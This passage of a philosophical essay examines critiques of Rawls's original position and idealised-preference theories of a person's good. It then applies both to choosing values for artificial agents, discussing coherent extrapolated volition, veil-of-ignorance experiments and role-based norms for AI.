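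He thought later philosophers protected the results of this contract by not mentioning it. In a passage quoted in *Racial assumptions in western political philosophy* (2025), he complains that Rawls, an American, wrote a whole book on justice without referring to American slavery and its legacy. Nozick based his theory on just acquisition and transfer, but wrote no more than two or three sentences about how far United States history had departed from them.

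Suppose a government seizes land from one group and gives it to another, and a century later its laws treat the two groups alike. Families in the first group now own 10 units of wealth each, and families in the second own 100. If everyone's wealth doubles in a generation, the gap grows from 90 to 180 without anyone breaking a rule. A theory that covers only the current rules gives no grounds for objecting to this gap.

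The gap would be unjust under Rawls's principles, which require fair opportunities and limit inequalities that do not help the worst off. Mills's objection still applies in a narrower form. In another society, the same gap might have come from a century of drought. Rawls's principles, which the parties choose for a society where everyone complies with them, would lead to much the same institutions in both societies. But only the first society has families with a claim to repayment for what the government took from them.

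The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Rawls's behalf that people need principles for a just society to recognise an injustice, and only then can they decide how to repair it. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argued that fair equality of opportunity could remedy the economic disadvantages left by racial oppression. Mills answered that distributing opportunities fairly is not the same as correcting a wrong. Shelby's proposal could remove much of the disadvantage, whatever its cause. Mills himself needs some standard of fair treatment to call the seizure of land unjust, but that standard does not determine who should pay, or how much.

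In later work Mills adapted the veil of ignorance for choosing principles of repair. The people behind it do not know their race, but they know that their society has a history of white domination and that they will live with its effects. Since any of them could turn out to be black, they have reason to choose principles that end unequal citizenship, racial exploitation and racial disrespect.

Mills deliberately puts a contingent feature, the history of white domination, into the starting position. He avoids over-inclusion because he presents it as history rather than human nature. But his principles apply only to societies with such a past, and a society with a different history of injustice would need a different description. *Rawls and Racial Justice* suggests that a theorist could instead consider these facts when testing principles for reflective equilibrium, where they might add to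 the justification of Rawls's theory.

### Hiding the trait, dropping it or appointing a trustee

Hiding a trait works well for sex and race, because neither affects anyone's ability to weigh principles. This removes a source of bias and leaves the rest of the original position unchanged. But the parties then have more kinds of life to consider. Jaggar (2015), in *On Susan Moller Okin’s “Reason and Feeling in Thinking about Justice”*, points out that Okin brings back much of the complexity that Rawls had avoided by rejecting benevolent, fully informed parties. A party who must think about the least advantaged woman needs to know which groups of women to compare, and the original position does not specify them. Jaggar adds that Okin never rejected the method but quietly stopped using it.

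Hiding ability also makes the result depend more heavily on the parties' rule of choice. In the village, the parties accepted a tax of 1 under either rule. If the tax instead takes 2 units from each of the 95 people, the average falls from 47.75 to 47.1, so parties who maximise the average reject it, but those who follow maximin still accept it. Parties who follow maximin would even accept a tax that lowered the 95 from 50 to 20 to raise the other five from 5 to 6, which almost nobody would think reasonable. A theorist who hides ability therefore needs some limit on what society must spend, such as a guaranteed level of care.

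Sometimes the theorist can drop the trait. Rawls could stop calling the parties heads of families with almost no effect on the rest of his theory, since he had another way to protect later generations. Dropping the requirement that citizens be fully cooperating would disrupt the theory much more. Kittay would add care to the primary goods, and Sen would replace the list with capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. Either change gives Sesha's needs a place in the theory but makes it harder to identify the worst-off group, which the difference principle requires. Nussbaum observes that the parties might instead choose an ample social minimum, which would not require a single ranking of everyone.

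The third remedy is to let someone else choose on behalf of people who cannot. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested, for his own moral theory, that the contracting parties could also act as trustees for people who cannot take part. Nussbaum rejects this remedy for Rawls's theory. She thinks it slights the dignity of dependent people, because they would enter the agreement only through someone who happens to care about them, while everyone else enters in their own right.

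That objection is convincing if only some people have trustees. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's parties are already, in effect, trustees for the citizens they represent. If every citizen has a trustee, Sesha enters on the same terms as a lawyer or a farmer, and only her trustee has to be able to reason.

Trustees who know whom they represent would start bargaining again. In the village, 95 would vote against the tax and five for it, so they could not agree unanimously. Behind a veil of ignorance, each trustee might represent any of the 100 people, so the choice is the same as when the theorist hides ability. Trusteeship therefore lets people who cannot reason about principles count, but the trustees still need the veil to be impartial. They also need to know what is good for someone like Sesha, who has little use for a larger income unless somebody spends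 it on her care.

The theorist must still decide who gets a trustee. Anyone choosing whose wishes an artificial agent should count faces the same question. Rawls says that we owe animals compassion but that they fall outside his theory of justice. He cannot defend excluding them on the grounds that they are unable to bargain if the theory includes Sesha, who cannot bargain either.

In *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark (2009) argues that the contracting parties should still be rational. A state that coerces people who can understand and act on reasons owes them a justification, and Stark thinks a contract among rational parties expresses this demand better than Nussbaum's list of capabilities. But Stark also thinks that people who will never be able to follow a justification are owed justice. The contract must give Sesha's neighbours a reason to pay for her care and also protect Sesha, who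 cannot follow a justification herself.

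## Idealising one person's preferences

A trustee who chooses for someone else has to know what is good for that person. The person's actual wishes are some guide, but people often want things out of ignorance. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You would probably bring the lemonade, because he would ask for it if he knew what you know. Many philosophers similarly define a person's good as what she would want under better conditions. These wants are her idealised preferences.

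The definition is meant to keep a person's good connected to what moves her, while allowing that she can be wrong about it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it might have nothing to do with her motives. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. If her good is what she would want with full information, marrying him can be bad for her by her own standards.

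Unlike a contract, this definition involves only one person, so there is nobody to bargain with. These theorists also mostly give the imagined chooser more knowledge, whereas Rawls's veil of ignorance takes it away. But the theorist still decides what the chooser is like, and a condition that looks like common sense may be as contingent as the farmers' taste for grain.

### Four versions

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of this approach in Victorian England, in *The Methods of Ethics*. Later versions include Richard Brandt's in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Peter Railton's in "Facts and Values" (1986), and that of Rawls, who calls his standard deliberative rationality.

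| Theorist | Conditions on the chooser | What they should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | She foresees every consequence of every course open to her, feels it in advance as she would at the time, and ignores whether it seems out of reach | Disappointment, neglect of later costs, and lost interest in things she thinks she cannot have |
| Brandt | She goes over all relevant available information repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments | Desires due to false beliefs, social pressure, untypical experiences or early deprivation |
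| Railton | She knows herself and her circumstances fully and vividly, reasons without error, and says what she would want her actual self to want | Ignorance, bad reasoning, and wants that suit only someone who knows everything |
| Rawls | She reviews plans of life in light of all the relevant facts, including what each would be like to carry out, and makes no mistakes about reasoning or her own desires | Miscalculation, and aims she would no longer want once she achieved them |

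Sidgwick's example is a man who drinks champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but does not feel them in advance, so foreseeing them is not enough to stop him. Sidgwick also refuses to define a person's good as whatever he will not regret, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may live "the life of a contented pig" until death without ever wishing for anything better. The chooser must therefore compare all the possible lives now, before any of them has changed him.

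Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. For example, someone who hoards money because she was hungry as a child might stop hoarding if she reminded herself, every time she refused to spend, that she has plenty. Brandt wanted the treatment to be free of value judgments, so the therapist may not use praise, blame or rewards.

Railton treats the idealised chooser as an adviser to the actual person. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. For example, an adviser who knows every street doesn't need a map, but he would want his actual self to look for one if he were lost.

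Rawls took his account of a person's good from Sidgwick and applied it to whole plans of life. The account belongs to the thin theory of the good, which is supposed to support his list of primary goods, so doubts about idealised preferences also apply to what the parties to his contract should want.

### What information leaves in place

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight cases in which idealising seems to correct a mistake. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens, and he stops caring about it once he learns this. Carlsmith says this is basically the only one of the eight in which idealising works simply by correcting a false belief about what the person is bringing about.

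Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She could know everything about the three cities and still have these preferences. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and full information might only help her bring that about. A theorist who idealises preferences only by adding information therefore can't rank the cities for Francene, and reaches the ugly conclusion that the colleague's failure is good for Harriet. Some theorists will accept this conclusion because they are defining what is good for Harriet, not what is right. Others need a further condition on which preferences count.

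Harriet also wishes she were free of her sadistic desire, so the theorist could let wishes about desires overrule the desires themselves. But Harriet wants both things, and Carlsmith asks why her wish about the desire should take priority. The rule gives a welcome result in her case, but if a woman raised to think anger unfeminine wishes she never felt it, the same rule would let that wish, a product of her upbringing, overrule her anger.

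Idealising someone as calm raises a similar problem. Calm helps Ernesto, another of Carlsmith's characters, who is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand. But it may also weaken the grief, love or indignation that shows someone what matters to her. Philosophers often recommend deciding in a "cool hour", and Carlsmith asks why people should not decide when their emotions are strong.

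Even asking what someone would prefer if he imagined the outcomes more vividly can favour one choice over another. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, although he knows that the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. But if he imagined playing the piano just as vividly, he might still buy it. To get the generous answer, the theorist has to add empathy, and if he also requires maturity, he is starting to describe the kind of adult he admires.

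Sidgwick considers two accounts of a person's good. The first forecasts what she would desire, and he says it involves only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no fundamental judgment of value. He prefers the second, which is closer to common sense and defines her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. This account gives her calm, long-term desire authority over her impulses, but it is no longer only a forecast.

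### The monastery and the town

Suppose Anna must decide whether to enter a monastery or to marry and run a shop in her home town. She cares equally about silence and company. The monastery scores 8 for silence and 2 for company, and the town scores 2 and 8. Each life is worth 5 to her, so she is torn.

The theorist now lets her imagine each life with perfect vividness, one after the other. Imagining a life makes her care more about what it offers. If she imagines the monastery first, the weight she gives silence rises from 0.5 to 0.7. By the time she imagines the town, she has begun to love silence, so the weight falls by only half as much, to 0.6. The monastery is then worth (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 2) = 5.6, and the town 4.4. If she had imagined the town first, the two values would be swapped.

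Brandt's repeated exposure does not help. If she keeps alternating between the two lives, and each scene moves her half as far as the one before, the weight on silence settles at about 0.63 and the monastery's value at about 5.8. Her verdict is then stable but still depends on where she started, even though she receives the same information in both orders and none of it is false.

Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the toothpaste she used that morning does not spoil the first taste. But if the theorist averages Anna's two verdicts, both lives are worth 5, as they were at the start. Varying the order works for ice cream because the toothpaste interferes with tastes the taster already has, whereas Anna does not yet have a settled preference for the order to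 interfere with.

The numbers are invented, and many people would surely reach the same decision in either order, but full information does not guarantee this. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. She will approve of having read the novel if her idealisation includes it, but will think she escaped brainwashing if it does not.

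### Whether one mind can hold every life

Anna would avoid the problem if she could appreciate both lives at once, as Sidgwick's chooser does. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this is unworkable. Reading about a life may not be enough to know what living it is like. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* sets out a similar claim by the philosopher L. A. Paul, that you cannot judge what it is like to have a child, even approximately, unless you have had one.

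Suppose the adviser lives all the possible lives in turn. Earlier lives will change how she experiences later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first kiss after many others. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. But she will have judged the lives differently at different stages, and someone has to decide which judgment counts.

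*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raised a related doubt about the adviser's character. Norlin (1995) explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Each life would develop or stifle some of a person's sensibilities, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves her tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

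Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, instead attacks the premise that the adviser must never err. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and a theory can allow that some pairs of lives have no exact ranking. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* denies that the best judge of a life is always someone who has led it, since a heroin addict would recommend heroin. This is a good reply, but it requires distinguishing experiences that inform a person from experiences that corrupt her. Anna's atheist brother might count a year of monastic discipline as corrupting.

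Sobel also suggested that an adviser who had known perfect lives might think her limited actual self would be better off dead. Another comment on the same post replies that it would be more sensible for her to want to improve that self.

Rosati also objects that a person may not care what her adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt, but a woman without empathy may be as unmoved by the adviser's recommendations as a chocolate-hater by a chocolate-lover's choice of dessert. Gerald Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, so the account can include the kind of person she wants to become. This helps only if the woman would like to be kinder.

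Norlin suggests a more modest standard, on which the adviser knows everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This would suit Sesha's trustee, who can find out what Sesha enjoys by letting her try it. A Sesha who could compare plans of life, by contrast, would have a very different mind and perhaps little interest in the music Sesha loves. The standard is less helpful for Anna, because she is capable of learning about both lives in either order.

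Murphy (1999) compares these worries with Sandel's objection that Rawls's parties are too abstract to choose. He quotes Sobel, who says that the limits removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rawls's parties have no particular attachments because they know too little about themselves, whereas the ideal adviser has experienced so many that none is clearly hers.

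### The same facts in different words

J. David Velleman objects in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations can move them differently. This objection applies however many lives the chooser can hold in mind. A timetable of Anna's day in the monastery shows that she will get up at three in the morning to sing psalms. A film might show the candles and the faces of the women beside her. Both are accurate. Brandt asks for vivid information, but that does not tell the therapist whether to use the timetable or the film, and the choice may settle what Anna wants.

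If the therapist uses every possible representation, the order matters again, and so does the time Anna spends on each. Sobel's later account suggests a better answer, which is to use the representation that most accurately conveys what the life would be like for her. This rules out a film that omits the cold. But Anna also cares about things she would not experience in the monastery, such as her parents' loneliness. She could imagine it as abandonment or as a sacrifice the whole family makes, and accuracy alone may not settle which representation to use.

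### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

These theorists are usually subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she would want them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked why such a theorist should want to improve anyone's desires. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the watch is meant to show a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they can fail to match a good that exists independently of them, but subjectivists deny that there is such a good. Enoch thinks it is ad hoc for them to idealise only because actual desires give implausible answers. He allows that theorists who openly aim to revise our ordinary idea of value are in a better position.

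Donald Hubin tries to avoid idealising by counting only a person's actual intrinsic desires, the things she now wants for their own sake. Enoch replies that Hubin still has to explain why only these desires count.

Sobel answers that idealisation does track independent facts, but these are ordinary facts about what an option would be like. The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart, for example, wanted the marriage she imagined. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, so a subjectivist has a reason to prefer it that does not assume any independent good. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

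Sobel's answer seems right about false beliefs and poor imagination, but it supports only conditions that give the chooser a more accurate picture. It supports requiring calm when panic distorts what Ernesto sees, but it gives no reason to remove Harriet's cruelty, since she may see her colleague's suffering clearly. The best defence of idealising therefore supports the thin version, which leaves some people torn. Sobel also concedes that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot supply a perfect forecast, and he had argued in 1994 that it cannot.

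### Who chooses the conditions

Carlsmith explains the difficulty by comparing people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a fixed place in its design. They could make Clippy cleverer and check that this aim had not changed, and they would not need to idealise it to find out what it valued. Human desires are tangled and have no such fixed place, so the idealising procedure has to produce a person's values, and there is nothing to check them against.

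Full information would also require an enormous mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. This larger self says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but cannot explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. On that view, Carlsmith's larger self may have to recommend creating the puppies.

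Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure, and each fails to settle the matter:

- The theorist can look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, but it does not say how to resolve conflicts among her desires.
- He can use the procedure she actually favours. She may be as torn about procedures as about lives, and she could not then be mistaken about which one to use. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for choosing the aims of an artificial agent, partly takes this route by asking what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.
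- He can use the procedure she would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and a procedure that brainwashed her could easily leave her approving of it.

Adding more checks does not settle how far to idealise. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and ten more copies check each step, Carlsmith sees no reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years.

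All reasonable procedures may lead to similar results, and even if they don't, they may still agree about a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake even if they disagree about everything subtler. This resembles Gaus's view of contracts, on which shared features may narrow the options without selecting one. Such partial agreement would be enough to keep Anna from taking up a life she would hate, but not to choose between two lives that each have something to offer her.

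Carlsmith concludes that a person must in the end decide which of her possible selves to listen to. A friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith says that the friend could reject this self and the procedure that produced it. That frees the friend from the theorist's conditions, but it weakens the view's original promise to explain how people can be wrong about what they ultimately want. Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary.

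A comment on the essay proposes idealising in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. Anna could spend a month at the monastery and a month working in the shop, then decide what else she needs to know. This is much safer than handing her life over to a galactic adviser, and is roughly what sensible people already do. The commenter grants, though, that even simple steps involve value judgments, because they can change the balance between conflicting desires, as Anna's choice of which month to spend first might.

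## Choosing values for an artificial agent

Even if engineers learn to build an artificial agent that reliably pursues whatever aim they give it, they still have to choose the aim. If the agent is powerful, their choice will affect many people who had no part in it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) would choose the aim by idealising people's preferences, and others by imagining a contract.

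The simplest aim for an artificial agent would be to do what people ask. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. An agent that understood intentions would avoid this mistake, but people also intend foolish and cruel things. The agent also could not safely rely on wants inferred from people's behaviour, because some people choose things that harm them, some want to see others fail, and people who have always been deprived may have learned to want less.

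The designers could instead give the agent a fixed list of values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks choosing glorious death in battle as the aim. A list from our own time might look no better in a thousand years. It would also be incomplete. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) supposes that human psychology has hundreds of separate drives and that the programmers capture only ten. An agent that pursued only those ten might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty, if liberty was not among them.

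### Coherent extrapolated volition

In an essay for the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should model the minds of the people now alive. It would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that these improved people share.

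The first three improvements resemble those that Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton imagined for a single person. The fourth improvement and the test of agreement make the proposal more like a contract.

Arbital counts everyone alive equally in choosing the agent's values, including small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but not the dead or other animals. If people would care about animals after reflection, the agent will protect animals anyway, whereas a designer who gave animals a vote at the start might be unable to undo a mistake. But the same reasoning would let the designers count only themselves, since their wishes after reflection would include everyone else if that were right. Arbital acknowledges this and gives a political reason for including everyone alive. The dead physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", but living people may object to being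 left out.

This is uncomfortably close to Gauthier's reason for leaving out people who cannot bargain. Infants and uncontacted tribes cannot object either. Arbital includes them partly because they will live in the future the agent shapes, but many animals will live in it too. A reader comments on the page that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. If the purpose is to give everyone a reason to cooperate, these people might want votes in proportion to the power they already have.

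Counting infants also raises the problem of Sesha's trustee. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so an agent that improved only the infant's own wishes might produce something very strange. He would let the improved wishes of humanity as a whole decide what happens to infants, and he raises the same question about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. They are included, but what they get depends mostly on other people's ideas of a good life.

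### Four improvements and a dam

Suppose the agent must decide whether to dam a river in a valley of 100 people. Sixty want the dam and 40 oppose it. Twenty-five of the supporters wrongly believe the dam will prevent floods, and 15 of the opponents wrongly believe it will kill the fish. When the agent corrects these mistakes, everyone who held them changes sides, and the valley divides 50 to 50. The two sides now disagree only about whether electric light is worth flooding the old graveyard.

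Yudkowsky expects knowledge to bring people closer to agreement. This is plausible when they disagree about facts, but in this case knowing more broke up a majority and left no agreement. Someone must also decide what counts as knowing enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preference-based theories cannot define "full information" themselves and have to borrow judgments about human flourishing from elsewhere.

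Thinking faster may help more. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Someone in the valley might likewise design a smaller dam that spares the graves. But Yudkowsky also uses "faster" to include thinking better, with extra neurons if necessary, and people might not understand the resulting wishes. If our distant improved selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we could not follow, he would let those selves stop us destroying cheesecakes but not make us fill our lives with cheesecake. This precaution is sensible, but the designer has supplied its attitude to risk, as Rawls supplied maximin.

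To explain the third improvement, Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve would not help Fred. Most readers will agree, but they already share Fred's ideal. A man brought up in a blood feud may be ashamed of his reluctance to kill and wish he were harder. In the valley, people who want to keep the graveyard may wish they were more faithful to the dead, while those who want the dam may wish they were less sentimental. Making them more like the people they wish they were would increase their disagreement.

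Yudkowsky adds the fourth improvement because he does not want to predict what people would become if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. Other people influence us, often for the better. But the designer then has to choose who influences whom. Suppose the people of the valley, still divided 50 to 50, spend years in ten schools of ten, and each comes to share the majority view in their school. If eight schools have six supporters and four opponents each, and the other two have one supporter and nine opponents each, the valley ends up with 80 supporters. Swapping the numbers of supporters and opponents in every school would produce 80 opponents instead.

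Real people do not conform so neatly, but Yudkowsky's proposal includes the company of others because it changes people. He suggests that the improved people may judge some influences, such as trashy television, not worth including. But some upbringing must already have shaped their judgment before they can decide this, and the designer has to choose that upbringing.

### When wishes conflict

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The agent therefore needs a common scale for the strength of wishes. If 60 people mildly want something and ten strongly oppose it, the opponents win by 70 to 60 if a strong wish counts seven times as much as a mild one, but lose by 60 to 50 if it counts five times as much. Harsanyi's parties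 needed a similar comparison between people.

Yudkowsky would require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. Where their wishes differ, the agent should leave their options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should call a programmer or shut down. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the agent should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

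Under-inclusion therefore does less harm here than in a contract theory, which has to produce a principle. If people agree about very little, the agent can do very little, and Yudkowsky thinks people may want only emergency first aid from it. But inaction is not neutral when people disagree about whether to act. In the divided valley, an agent that does nothing gives the dam's opponents what they want, though it would favour the dam's supporters if the dam already existed. The designer, like Rawls, has to specify what happens if there is no agreement.

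Arbital describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for combining people's wishes, in which delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this lets a malicious delegate extort the others. Suppose one delegate in 100 would, as dictator, torment everyone else, leaving each of them worse off by 100, while any other dictator would leave each of them better off by 1. The lottery is then worth about 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to an ordinary delegate, so the tormentor can demand everything in return for doing no harm. The trumpeter in Braithwaite's example makes a milder version of the same threat.

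Yudkowsky hopes for agreement because he thinks hatreds tend to cancel. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up. But hatreds cancel only when they are mutual. The members of a large majority that despises a small minority would agree with each other, so their hatred would add up too.

He accepts the danger that, if 80 per cent of humanity were selfish even after improvement, they might vote to take away the other 20 per cent's say. He still refuses to begin with a bill of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Instead, he considers a "Last Judge", one tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

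Arbital suggests a more elaborate check. The agent would work out the improved wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and let them veto the result. After a veto, it would start again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would use unchecked power without regard for others. If the contributors vetoed that result too, it would shut down. The check guards against a real danger, but it gives the contributors a power nobody else has. The second attempt also builds concern for others into the parties instead of finding out whether they have it.

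### Letting the improved people change the procedure

Yudkowsky offers his definition as a starting procedure and does not expect anyone to live under it forever. Its first task is to find out what procedure the improved people would prefer. They might replace it with a constitution or switch it off. He says the programmers therefore need only a starting point that is good enough.

He supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. Neither side would listen if told to adopt the other's values, so each would advise the other to consult the improved wishes of all humanity. Like the veil of ignorance, this rules out advice that depends on who is giving it. It also lets each side accept the procedure while privately expecting to be proved right.

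Arbital makes a similar comparison with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The electron, however, has a mass whichever method they use. On Arbital's theory, the right thing for a person to do is what that person's improved self would want, so no independent fact shows which way of improving people is accurate.

Revision can still correct a good deal, since the improved people can fix anything they notice the designers forgot. It is less help when the mistake is in the rule for making changes. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer majority rule and 40 prefer to require unanimity. If they start with majority rule, the 60 keep it, but if they start with unanimity, the 40 can block any change. Either way, the group keeps the rule it started with.

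A right to revise an agent's starting definition makes the designer's initial choice matter less, but the designer still has to make one. Yudkowsky recognises this. He decides against starting with an agent that grants each individual's wishes separately, because people could not get from there back to a collective decision. He also admits that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He is content with any of these results as long as the future is a nice place to live. That may be reasonable if one thinks the likely alternative is extinction, but it relies on the designer's own idea of a nice place to live.

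### Choosing principles behind a veil

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that designers should look for the true morality. Even if they found it, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, and would have to impose it. He suggests several fairer methods, such as asking what principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

He expects them to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, because they would still know they had their own lives to lead. They might also give priority to the worst off. On a strong version of that principle, AI would not count as aligned with human values until it benefited the poorest people in the world.

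These parties value their autonomy, as Rawls's parties do, but they also need a description of the technology. Gabriel says they would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's product and a system that helps to run public health care. If the theorist tells them only that the technology is "AI", they may agree on safety and little else. The strong principle about the worst off might suit a system that manages an economy, but it would be odd to call a program that only corrects lawyers' spelling misaligned because it doesn't help the worst off. Rawls similarly said that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions.

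Existing agreement on AI ethics is just as thin. Gabriel describes a review of 84 documents on the subject, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what these principles require. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in writing them.

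Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the method in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees in separate fields, though the other three members were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants expected a bonus for every tree they harvested. They had to choose a principle for an AI assistant, either to help those with the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

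In the first four studies, participants who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. Their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high in the first study, which had 239 participants, and 2.6 times as high in the second, which had 890. If a third of the informed participants had chosen this principle, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 57 per cent of the uninformed ones did. The effect also appeared when participants controlled a figure in a live game, and when they knew that the rest of the group were programs. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no statistically significant effect.

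Participants then each received a new field and chose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known it. Most people who had chosen the larger harvest and now stood to lose changed their minds, whether or not they had known their field at first. This is some support for Rawls's hope that people will go on accepting principles chosen behind the veil, although the second choice was hypothetical and the full harvesting bonus in the first study was only £1.50.

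Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just decided to help "the most disadvantaged" is likely to mention fairness. The fifth study suggests that the phrase "the most disadvantaged" may influence the choice.

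The experimenters hid only one fact from these parties. The parties knew their own moral beliefs and their taste for risk, and they wanted trees because trees earned them money. They could choose neither a guaranteed minimum for everyone, the most popular choice in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, nor an assistant that asked each person before helping. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more principles and comparing cultures.

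### Roles, bargains and what counts as a value

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say it is far from clear how to put coherent extrapolated volition into practice. They also doubt that any developer has an incentive to build one AI that serves all humanity impartially. They prefer many systems, each following norms for its social role that the people concerned have agreed on. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a good assistant would respect its user's values without manipulating the user or harming others. They point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers in training already judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not simply whether they enjoy it.

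This proposal assumes less about the parties, who need to gain from cooperating but do not need to rank every possible future the same way. The designer still has to decide who has a stake and what makes an agreement fair. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that wrote copyrighted stories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. That seems fair only to someone who already accepts copyright. Roles also reflect the habits of the societies that made them. In many households a good servant never contradicted the master, so a designer who copied that role would also preserve the master's privileges.

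If people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group run its own system where this hardly affects anyone else, or use norms that people would hypothetically accept. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms outsiders, and they hope for at least minimal safety standards.

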